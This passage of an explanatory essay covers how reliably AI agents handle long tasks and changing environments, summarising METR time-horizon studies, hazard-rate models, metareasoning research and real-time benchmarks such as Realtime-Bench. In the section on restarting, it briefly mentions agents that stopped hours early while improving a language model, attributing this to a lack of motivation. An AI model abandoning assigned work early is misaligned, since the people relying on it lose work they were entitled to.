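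Telling a model to check its earlier work was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks used up their context and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks themselves. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better. This is easy with a running total, because the model needs only the latest total, but a hospital planner still needs to know what was decided earlier in the day.

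Thinking also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, the thinking version of the same model, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were equally likely at every word, GPT-5 made one about every 9,750 words.

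The researchers then tested whether voting could replace this serial thinking. They had Gemma3 12B write either a chain of thought or many immediate answers, using about the same number of tokens, and took the most common of the immediate answers as the vote. Voting was only slightly better than a single immediate answer and far worse than the chain of thought.

This comparison covers one small model, and voting does much better on some mathematics problems. A model could also, in theory, learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers repeated the single-turn test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. The models failed to multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but managed substantially longer chains with it.

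### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Real work doesn't come in steps of equal size, so METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested a simple rule that could explain why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent that has succeeded so far has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For example,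 an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The rule also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to do them more reliably. Tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For 99% success, tasks should be about a seventieth as long. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

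People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. This may be because people are better at noticing and repairing their errors. Ord also pointed out that the human figures mix people of different ability. The less able fail early, and those who remain make the group look more reliable as tasks get longer.

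In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate for AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that had fitted a more flexible curve, known as a Weibull curve, to METR's results. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls during a task when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The analysis estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to an agent and a person with the same 50% horizon.

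| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On these figures, a person would be about three times as likely as the agent to complete a very long task, but less likely to complete a short one. Ord warned that the ends of the curve are uncertain. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and it puts the length of task an agent can complete with 99% success at 20 times the Weibull estimate.

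### What repeated runs add

A curve of success rate against task length, drawn from many tasks, can't show how the chance of failure changes within any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one. It succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Of the attempts that survive the first hour, 24% fail in the second, and of those that survive the second, 19% fail in the third. The agent seems to become steadier because easy tasks make up a growing share of the surviving attempts, even though its chance of failure per hour stays the same within each task.

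Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can never rule out a hazard that rises during a task, a problem Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Zhao's solution is to look at repeated runs of the same task. In the example, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is what a constant hazard produces. A rising hazard would make the two-hour task harder than two separate one-hour runs, and a falling hazard would make it easier.

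Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose hazard clearly fell. For the five leading models in METR's older data, it appeared to rise. The result held when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, so a shared technical fault is a less likely explanation. In the newer data, nine of the ten leading models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts.

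The paper is a preprint by a single researcher and depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm, such as that easy and hard tasks are equally common at every length. Even if the assumptions hold, the rise could mean either that agents make more errors as they continue or that the difficulty of a task for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. Zhao says researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out which. Sinha and colleagues' running total is a simple case of such a test, and models that didn't reason in writing made errors more often as it went on.

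METR's observations suggest that AI models often fail for reasons other than getting worse as they work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying with the same method would help only with the mixed third.

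### METR's horizons in late 2026

The original 2025 paper gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 on the new set, compared with every 165 days on the old one. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

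*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), gave a further update in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when judgement mattered. The models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

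A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a skilled person, not how long the AI worked. METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. At four times the speed, an agent would finish a 16-hour task in four hours. The horizons are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can keep going for days. They are better evidence of how long a connected piece of work it can manage, because METR leaves out tasks that split easily into parts. For example, it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex program, where each fix uncovers a new problem.

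The human times are uncertain. METR usually averages only the attempts in which people succeeded, and the people it hires know less about a project than the project's regular staff would. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than average, by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be anything from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in all these tests.

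A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

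### From tests to ordinary work

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but ordinary projects often have neither. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. For example, code can pass every automatic test and still be too confusing to maintain.

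Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is large and growing. He cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completed much shorter pieces of real work than forecasts based on METR's results implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. The companies' figures cover work that people chose to give to AI, which may differ from METR's tasks in other ways besides being messier. But the figures come from conditions closer to those in which someone would ask an AI to plan a project.

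Researchers who test agents also define the task and the measure of success in advance. A company asking an AI to plan a new product would have to define both itself, or let the AI decide what counts as progress.

### A year in a locked room

Even with perfect memory and accuracy, a mind like a person's might not be able to stay on one problem for days. Gwern examines a chamber from the Japanese animated series *Dragon Ball Z* in which people live through a year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speed-up. The people inside can't leave early, receive supplies or communicate with anyone.

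Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for a year of isolated work. A researcher whose laptop failed, or who needed a single answer by email, would be stuck for the rest of the year. A group could talk among themselves, but might all become convinced of the same bad idea, with no outsider to tell them it was crazy. Programmers could return with a year's worth of improvements, but couldn't release a prototype after six months to see how customers liked it. Hedge-fund analysts might do better because they could take most of their data with them.

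People would also have little reason to go in. The chamber doesn't stop them ageing, so a person who spent 12 years there earning degrees would come out 12 years older, after living in what is effectively a prison. Gwern expects companies would have to pay millions to send a small team. The extra time would mainly attract people in a race where finishing first is worth a great deal.

Gwern nevertheless thinks that most of these drawbacks don't apply to an emulated brain, and that sceptics about fast minds may be picturing the locked chamber. An emulation could use the internet, though a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. It could work on something else in the meantime or slow itself to normal speed. It could also study for 12 doctorates without growing old.

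### What restarting can fix

If someone can save an AI's state and run it again, tiredness and ageing need not accumulate. An emulated person who became bored or lonely could continue from a copy made when they felt fresh. A mind with centuries of experience might also become set in its ways, and an earlier copy would be more flexible. But the earlier copy would lack whatever the mind had learned since. Its owner could give it notes, but these would leave some of that learning out.

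Today's language models usually keep the same parameters throughout a run, so a long project doesn't make them permanently more rigid. But their work can get worse during a run as mistakes and abandoned ideas fill the context. Clearing the context removes these, along with any useful results the agent hasn't saved. If the agent restarts from a summary that contains a false assumption, the new run begins with the same error.

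A second copy that hasn't seen the first one's reasoning can look for such errors, much as a colleague would. But copies of one model share the same training, so they may all miss the same error. A person from another field, a different model or a real-world test is more likely to reveal it. Restarting also can't fix a lack of motivation that every copy shares. The agents that stopped hours early when improving a language model might well do so again if restarted.

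## What happens when the world changes while the AI is thinking?

A plan can go out of date while the planner is still improving it. Someone comparing cinema seats may choose the best pair just after another customer has booked them. Because delay can do harm even when the computing is free, a planner who stops early can do better than one who keeps looking for improvements. A faster thinker can do more planning before things change, but it still has to judge when to stop, and in recent experiments many language models judged this badly.

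### When is more thinking worth it?

Suppose a family choosing a flat could spend another evening comparing the ones they have seen. They think there is a 20% chance that this would lead them to a flat they value at £1,000 more, so the expected gain is £200. But there is also a 5% chance that somebody else will take their favourite that evening, which would leave them £2,000 worse off. The expected loss is £100, so they should keep comparing. A few evenings later, the chance of finding a better flat has dropped to 5%. The expected gain is now £50, which is less than the expected loss, so they should sign.

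The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this kind of reasoning to machines in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus what is lost by running it, which is usually time. A machine should keep thinking as long as some further computation has a positive value, and then act.

The rule is hard to follow exactly because nobody knows what a line of thought will reveal before pursuing it. A planner has to use experience to estimate the gain, which also takes time. Looking only one step ahead can also mislead. If a proof is useful only when it is complete, the first half has no value alone, and a planner who judged each half separately would never begin.

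Choosing what to think about can matter as much as speed. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997, it examined about 200 million chess positions a second, while Kasparov examined about three. He nearly matched it by concentrating on the few moves worth examining.

### Algorithms that can stop at any time

A planner can stop early only if it already has a usable answer. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) give the example of a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Each object comes into view from behind a partition, and the robot must identify it before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot studies an object, the more likely it is to be right. But the objects arrive at irregular intervals and the belt may speed up, so the robot can't count on a fixed amount of time for each.

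Dean and Boddy recommend anytime algorithms, a term they coined. Such an algorithm has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted, and its answers tend to improve the longer it runs. A method that gives no answer until it finishes is a poor choice for the conveyor belt, because a right answer that comes too late is as bad as no answer.

They also worked out how to divide thinking time among several decisions with different deadlines, assuming that each decision gains less and less from further thought. Suppose it is 10:00, and a planner has one decision due at 10:30 and another at 11:00. Thinking after 10:30 can help only the later decision, so the planner reserves that half-hour for it. The planner then gives each minute before 10:30 to whichever decision would gain more from it. This will often be the earlier one, because the later one already has half an hour reserved.

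Planning can also delay the work it is supposed to speed up. In *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, Boddy and Dean (1989) simulated a robot courier on a grid with a fifth of its squares blocked. The robot could plan its path in advance or head for its destination and go around obstacles as it met them. Without a planned path, a trip took about three times as long.

Suppose the robot moves one square a second and has to travel 30 squares. The trip takes about 90 seconds without a plan and 30 with one, so planning saves 60 seconds of travel.

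| Planning time per square | Total planning time | Arrival time with a full plan |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0 s | 90 s |
| 3 s | 90 s | 120 s |
| 1 s | 30 s | 60 s |
| 0.3 s | 9 s | 39 s |
| 0.03 s | 0.9 s | 31 s |

The slowest planner would arrive sooner if it set off at once. A planner ten times faster arrives in less than half the time it would take without a plan. Planning another ten times faster saves only eight seconds, because the robot still has to make the journey.

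Even the slow planner can benefit from thinking if it keeps acting while it thinks. When the courier has several deliveries, Boddy and Dean's method lets it plan later trips while it is making earlier ones. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* describes the choice the planner then repeatedly faces between searching further to become more confident about its next action and starting the one that looks best so far.

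### A model of the best stopping time

A simple model shows how speed and delay interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from any experiment. Suppose that after t minutes of thinking, a plan has reached a quality of

1 − e^(−t/τ),

where 1 is the best possible plan and τ (tau) depends on the thinker's speed. After τ minutes, the quality is 63% of the maximum, and after three times as long it is 95%. A thinker ten times as fast has a τ ten times smaller.

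Meanwhile, the situation may change in a way that makes the plan useless. If such changes happen at an average rate of λ (lambda) per minute, the chance that the plan still fits after t minutes is e^(−λt). The plan's expected value is its quality multiplied by this chance:

V(t) = (1 − e^(−t/τ)) · e^(−λt).

At first, the plan improves faster than it goes out of date. Later, the improvements become small while the risk of a change stays the same. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives the best time to stop:

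t* = τ ln(1 + 1/(λτ)).

The table uses λ = 0.1, or one such change every ten minutes on average. The last column gives the value for a thinker that ignores the formula and always thinks for ten minutes.

| τ | Best stopping time | Quality of the plan | Chance it still fits | Expected value | Value after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
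| 1 minute | 2.4 minutes | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 minutes | 28 seconds | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 minutes | 4 seconds | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The first tenfold increase in speed adds about 0.47 to the expected value, the second 0.23 and the third 0.05. A faster thinker gets these gains only if it also stops sooner. A thinker with a τ of 0.1 minutes has an almost perfect plan after half a minute. If it keeps thinking for ten minutes, there is a 63% chance that the plan no longer fits.

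The expected value depends only on the product λτ. If the thinker becomes ten times faster and the world also changes ten times faster, the expected value stays the same.

The model often overstates the harm of delay because it assumes that a change makes the whole plan worthless and that the thinker ignores news until it has finished. In practice, part of a plan usually remains useful, and a planner can use new information as it arrives. Some decisions, such as a sealed bid due on Friday, also have a fixed deadline before which nothing relevant will change. In those cases, the thinker has no reason to stop early, and a faster thinker can use its full speed advantage.

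### How often to reconsider a plan

A planner also has to decide how often to review a plan it is already carrying out. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in an unpredictable, changing environment. Researchers can adjust both the robot and the environment to run experiments on this kind of question. Pollack and Ringuette expected that the best way for the robot to manage its thinking would depend largely on the environment.

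Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld to compare bold and cautious agents. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. Their experiments showed that it can be useful for an agent to filter its options, dismissing any that conflict with its current plan without studying them in detail. Tileworld's developers later repeated and extended the experiments and found that the value of filtering depended significantly on the environment.

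A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each review takes c minutes, the agent works for T minutes between reviews, and changes that spoil the plan arrive at a rate of λ per minute. On average, the agent follows a spoiled plan for about T/2 minutes before it notices. The share of time lost to reviews and wasted work is then roughly

c/T + λT/2,

which is smallest when T = √(2c/λ).

If a review takes one minute and the plan is spoiled every 50 minutes on average, the agent should review it every ten minutes. It then loses about 18% of its time. A cautious agent that reviews its plan after every minute of work loses half its time, nearly all of it on reviews. A bold agent that works for an hour before reconsidering loses about 42%, because it often keeps following a spoiled plan.

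When changes come four times as often, the agent should review its plan twice as often, and even then it loses about 31% of its time. Faster thinking lets an agent be more cautious, because it can check its plan more often and still lose less time. If a review takes a hundredth of a minute, the agent in the original example can check its plan every minute and lose only about 2%.

### Language models in games that don't wait

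Most tests of AI agents pause the environment while the model thinks. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three simple games that keep running while the agent thinks. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards food that disappears after a while. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner that acts on its own. If the agent hasn't chosen a move in time, the game makes a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

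The researchers compared two kinds of agent. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3 and responded to every change immediately, with little reasoning. The planning agent used R1, which writes long chains of thought, and reasoned at length before carrying out several steps. The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results wouldn't depend on hardware. The game advanced one step every 32,000 tokens at the lowest time pressure and one every 4,000 at the highest. Each agent played 32 times in each setting, and the researchers scaled the scores from 0 to 1.

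At medium difficulty, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 at the lowest time pressure to 0.05 at the highest, because the game changed while the agent was still planning for an earlier state. In one game of Snake, the agent crashed into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was thinking.

Time pressure hardly affected the reactive agent, but it scored much lower on harder games. With 8,000 tokens per step, its average score fell from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.15 on the hard one. In the same game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself, and could not avoid a collision three moves later. The planning agent had detected this trap, but too late to act on it.

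Wen and colleagues then ran both agents at once in a design they call AgileThinker. One agent plans without interruption. Near the end of each step, the other reads the latest game state and what the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. This design scored 0.90 at the lowest time pressure and 0.58 at the highest. As the games became harder, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.50. It used more computation than either agent alone, but the planning agent could not have solved its problem by writing more tokens before each move.

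When the researchers forced R1 to answer within the limit, it scored 0.01 in a setting where the reactive agent scored 0.39. R1 usually hadn't reached a sensible move when they cut it off. Having the planner write a small program to choose the moves helped in Freeway, where a simple method works, but did worse than choosing moves directly in the other two games.

The researchers also repeated the comparison in wall-clock time, with a new step every six minutes.

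| Agent | Overcooked | Snake | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Planning agent | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Both together | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The models wrote about 21 tokens a second, so 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. The planner was failing even at that pace, which most people would find tediously slow for one move in Snake. At 750 tokens a second, the same 8,000 tokens would take about 11 seconds, which is still too slow for ordinary play. The planner needed to use far fewer tokens per move as well as generate them faster.

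### Three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) tested 12 newer models on 50 tasks that require quick action. Twenty are games, and 30 take place on imitation websites, where an agent might have to win an auction for $3,600 or less or reserve a cinema seat before it is taken. The model receives a new screenshot every second and a list of the things it can click. If it is busy when a screenshot arrives, it may miss that one and see a later one.

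The researchers ran the tasks with three different clocks:

- On the Wall Clock, the task continues for as long as the model actually takes to respond, including delays on the company's servers.
- On the Paused Clock, the task stops while the model thinks.
- On the Token Clock, every 64 tokens the model writes cost one second of simulated time, however long the servers take.

A reply of 640 tokens takes ten seconds on the Token Clock and no time on the Paused Clock. The table shows what percentage of tasks two of the models each completed with low and high reasoning effort. The Wall Clock figures come from the first of three runs.

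| Model and effort | Paused Clock | Token Clock | Wall Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70 | 30 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70 | 34 | 24 |

At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the world paused while it was thinking, but only 14% when the world kept changing. More reasoning helped both models on the Paused Clock and hurt them on the other two.

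Tang and colleagues describe the effect of more reasoning under time pressure as mixed. Kimi K3, for example, improved from 24% to 36% on the Token Clock. But with 50 tasks, that 12-point gain is only six tasks, so chance could explain some of these results.

The Wall Clock results are more reliable because they come from three runs. Nine models had both low and high effort settings. When they had to reason while the task continued, six of them averaged lower scores at high effort, by up to seven points, and the other three improved by about one point or less. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live averaged 13.3% at low effort and 10.7% at high effort. The paper gives it as an example of improvement, based on its rise from 6% to 8% in the first run alone.

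A quick answer is of little use if the model often chooses the wrong action. Jev 1.13, a model built to make quick choices, took about half a second per decision but completed only 12% on average. It attempted only the web tasks, because it can't read screenshots. GPT-6 Astra took about four seconds per decision and was by far the best model on the Wall Clock. Its best run reached 44%, and at high effort it completed 36% of the tasks in all three runs.

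### People on the same tasks

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task. They could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting.

| | Games | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | About 28% | 52.2% |
| Best agent | 31.7% | 52.2% |

In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People also had the advantage of watching the screen continuously, whereas the models received only one image a second. A car or an enemy can move a lot between two images.

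The web result is harder to interpret. People completed the task in only 11 of 150 attempts, although the researchers designed the tasks to be feasible for them. Many tasks had unfamiliar, detailed rules, which the models could take in faster. Someone who works with a booking system every day would probably do much better than a participant seeing an imitation of one for the first time.

### What went wrong

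To find out why models failed on the Wall Clock, Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the records and choose one main cause for each failure. Of the 2,326 failures it could classify, it attributed 19% to thinking for too long, 13% to acting or waiting at the wrong moment, and 9% to missing a change in the situation. In another 21%, the tested model hadn't finished, sometimes because the servers were slow. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes, such as clicking in the wrong place or misreading the task. The exact shares are uncertain because they rely on the judgement of a model that was itself one of those tested.

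In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to move. It noted the deadline but kept checking the same coordinates, and its first decision took 12.5 seconds. In a driving game, GPT-6 Astra saw a gap in the road ahead, with clear road to its right, but chose to wait a second and crashed.

A third case did not require fast reactions. GPT-5.6 Sol had to stop customers from booking two cancelled cruises, and it closed both. Then an update to the orders reopened one of them. The model received a screenshot showing this, waited ten seconds and moved on to something else as if the job were still done.

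### Can models learn to think faster when they must?

The models in both experiments had learned mostly from tasks that don't change while the model thinks, such as mathematics problems, so their training had taught them little about when to answer quickly. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on games that kept running while it thought. Their versions of Frogger and Snake advanced one step every 400 tokens at the lowest time pressure and one every 50 at the highest, which gives a model writing 50 tokens a second one second per move.

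Their training had three parts:

- The model practised in games that did not wait.
- It received each new state of the game while it was still reasoning, so it could change its mind.
- The games started slowly and sped up over the course of training.

The researchers compared the result with the same model trained in other ways. The table shows how much of its reward each version lost between the lowest and highest time pressure, on tasks it had trained on and on a new task in each game.

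| Version | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in games that wait | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| The same model with a second thread choosing moves | 60% | 52% |
| Trained with a fixed limit on each chain of thought | 43% | 54% |
| Trained with all three methods | 18% | 31% |

The second row shows the AgileThinker design, which coped better with time pressure than the model alone but scored low even when the games were slow. Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that acted without reasoning. It never ran out of time, but it scored lower than the fully trained version even at the highest time pressure, so reasoning still helped when the model kept it short.

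The researchers added the parts of their method one at a time in Snake to measure what each contributed. On familiar tasks at the highest time pressure, a model trained in games that pause while it thinks earned 0.02 of the maximum reward. Training in games that keep moving raised this to 0.55, then letting the model see new states while reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85.

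The versions failed in different ways on the new Frogger task, which required crossing the road and coming back. At the highest time pressure, the model trained in games that wait lost every game because it was too slow. The version with a fixed limit never ran out of time but made a bad move in 76% of games. The fully trained version won 69% of games, was too slow in 19% and made a bad move in 12%.

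These are large gains, but they come from one small model in two simple games. The researchers also controlled the speed of the games during training, which nobody can do with a hospital or a market. They appear to have trained a separate version for each level of time pressure, so each version was tested at the pace it had trained at. An agent in the real world often has to work out how much time it has.

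### How much of the loss is permanent?

Some of the loss comes from delays in serving the model. At low effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 44% of tasks when the Token Clock counted each token as 1/64 of a second, but only 18% on the Wall Clock, where it took 3.7 seconds per decision. The Token Clock leaves out the time needed to send a screenshot to the server, read it and begin a reply. Better hardware and software could reduce all of these delays without changing the model's reasoning.

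Tang and colleagues also varied how much time each token counts for, which has the same effect as changing the model's writing speed. All the results below are for low effort.

| Tokens per simulated second | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30% | 56% | 22% |
| 64 | 44% | 54% | 24% |
| 128 | 56% | 58% | 58% |
| No limit | 62% | 60% | 60% |

For Opus 5, the gains from more speed shrank in much the same way as in the model of the best stopping time. Kimi K3 gained almost nothing from the first doubling of speed and 34 points from the second, perhaps because many of its answers had been arriving just too late. Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly benefited from more speed. By 128 tokens a second, all three were within six points of their results with unlimited time, so speeds already on sale in 2026 would remove most of the loss caused by the world changing while the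 AI thinks.

Better training could remove more of it, as the results in Frogger and Snake suggest. Preparing in advance would help too. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* proposes that a system analyse problem-solving offline and give more weight to the challenges it expects to meet.

Other limits would remain. With the Paused Clock, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still failed 30% of the tasks at high effort, even though their thinking used up no time. An agent also can't respond to a change before any sign of it arrives, and actions such as turning a car take time however quickly the agent decides. As long as thinking takes some time, some events will be too fast for it. But for a given task, the loss can become very small. In the model of the best stopping time, it falls to about 1% when changes are a thousand times slower than the thinker.

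### From seconds to months

The speed of each decision matters much less in a project that lasts months, so the delays that ruined the games of Snake would have little effect. Suppose a relevant change happens every 30 days on average, and a person's plan has a τ of five days. By the same formula, the person should spend about ten days planning, which gives an expected value of 0.62. An AI that thinks 100 times faster should spend about eight hours planning, which gives an expected value of 0.99.

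But the formula covers only the changes that happen before work begins. If the work then takes 60 days, the chance that nothing relevant changes from the start of planning to the end of the project is about 10% for the person and 13% for the AI. Finishing the first plan sooner makes little difference, because most of the changes will come during the work.

A fast thinker's larger advantage is that it can revise the plan sooner. If two changes are expected during a 60-day project, a person who needs ten days for each revision could spend a third of the project following an outdated plan. An AI that needs eight hours for each revision would spend less than a day in total doing so. This assumes that both notice each change immediately and that a revision takes as long as the original plan. People can often repair part of a plan much faster.

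Slow reactions in the games are therefore weak evidence about long plans, since an AI that is too slow to avoid a car in Frogger may still have ample time to reorganise a building project. Failing to notice that a fact has changed, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the cancelled cruise, is better evidence because it can ruin a plan at any speed. A long project may make this failure more likely, because the agent has more old decisions to track and may see the relevant news only once, among thousands of other messages.

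Changing the plan partway through a long project is also disruptive. When a hospital is moving to a new building, a fast AI could produce a better timetable every few hours. But the managers may already have booked the ambulances and told the staff when to work, and each new timetable would mean changing those arrangements and risking confusion. They would do better to keep the old timetable unless the new one is much better.

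## How far ahead can more thinking see?

More thinking improves a forecast only until the remaining errors come from facts nobody knows. Where small errors grow quickly, as in the weather, a thousand years of thinking may extend a forecast hardly any further than a day of thinking would. But people also miss many events that they could have foreseen with more time or attention. A planner can still prepare for events that nobody could foresee.

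### How small errors grow

Suppose a forecaster's figure for today's temperature is wrong by 0.1 degrees, and the error doubles every day. After five days the forecast is wrong by 3.2 degrees. If that is the largest error the forecaster can accept, the forecast is useful for five days.

In general, if the initial error is δ and errors grow at a constant rate λ, the error after time t is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ. Solving δe^(λT) = Δ for T gives the prediction horizon:

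T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Systems in which tiny errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which errors grow about 2.7-fold. If errors double daily, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision then adds only ln(1,000)/0.69, or about ten, days to the horizon.

More thinking reduces only some kinds of error. Suppose half of the 0.1-degree error comes from the thermometer and half from shortcuts in the calculation. Perfect calculation would halve the error and extend the forecast by one day, but further calculation would add nothing. More thinking might produce a better theory of the weather or a design for a better thermometer, but somebody would still have to build the thermometer and take the reading.

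*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted in a simplified game, where the ball bounces between three discs with radii of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres between them. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows at least fivefold at each bounce. An uncertainty the size of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is too large to tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Improving that precision a millionfold, to the size of an atom, adds only eight or nine more, and quantum mechanics rules out predicting much further.

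### What limits weather forecasts

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the weather as their main example of chaos. Forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily for decades. But more than about ten days ahead, they say, a detailed simulation does worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that time of year. They note that the improvement in forecasts looks linear, and suspect this is because forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day.

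The formula is too optimistic about the weather, because λ isn't constant there. Errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with an idealised example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose such a model gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes adds not another seven days but 3.5, because errors in the newly visible features grow twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

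7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days.

Halving the width of the boxes three times gives a forecast that is good for about 13 days. If the boxes shrink in all three directions, the computer has 512 times as many to handle. Even unlimited computing power would add less than another day to the forecast. Palmer says nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

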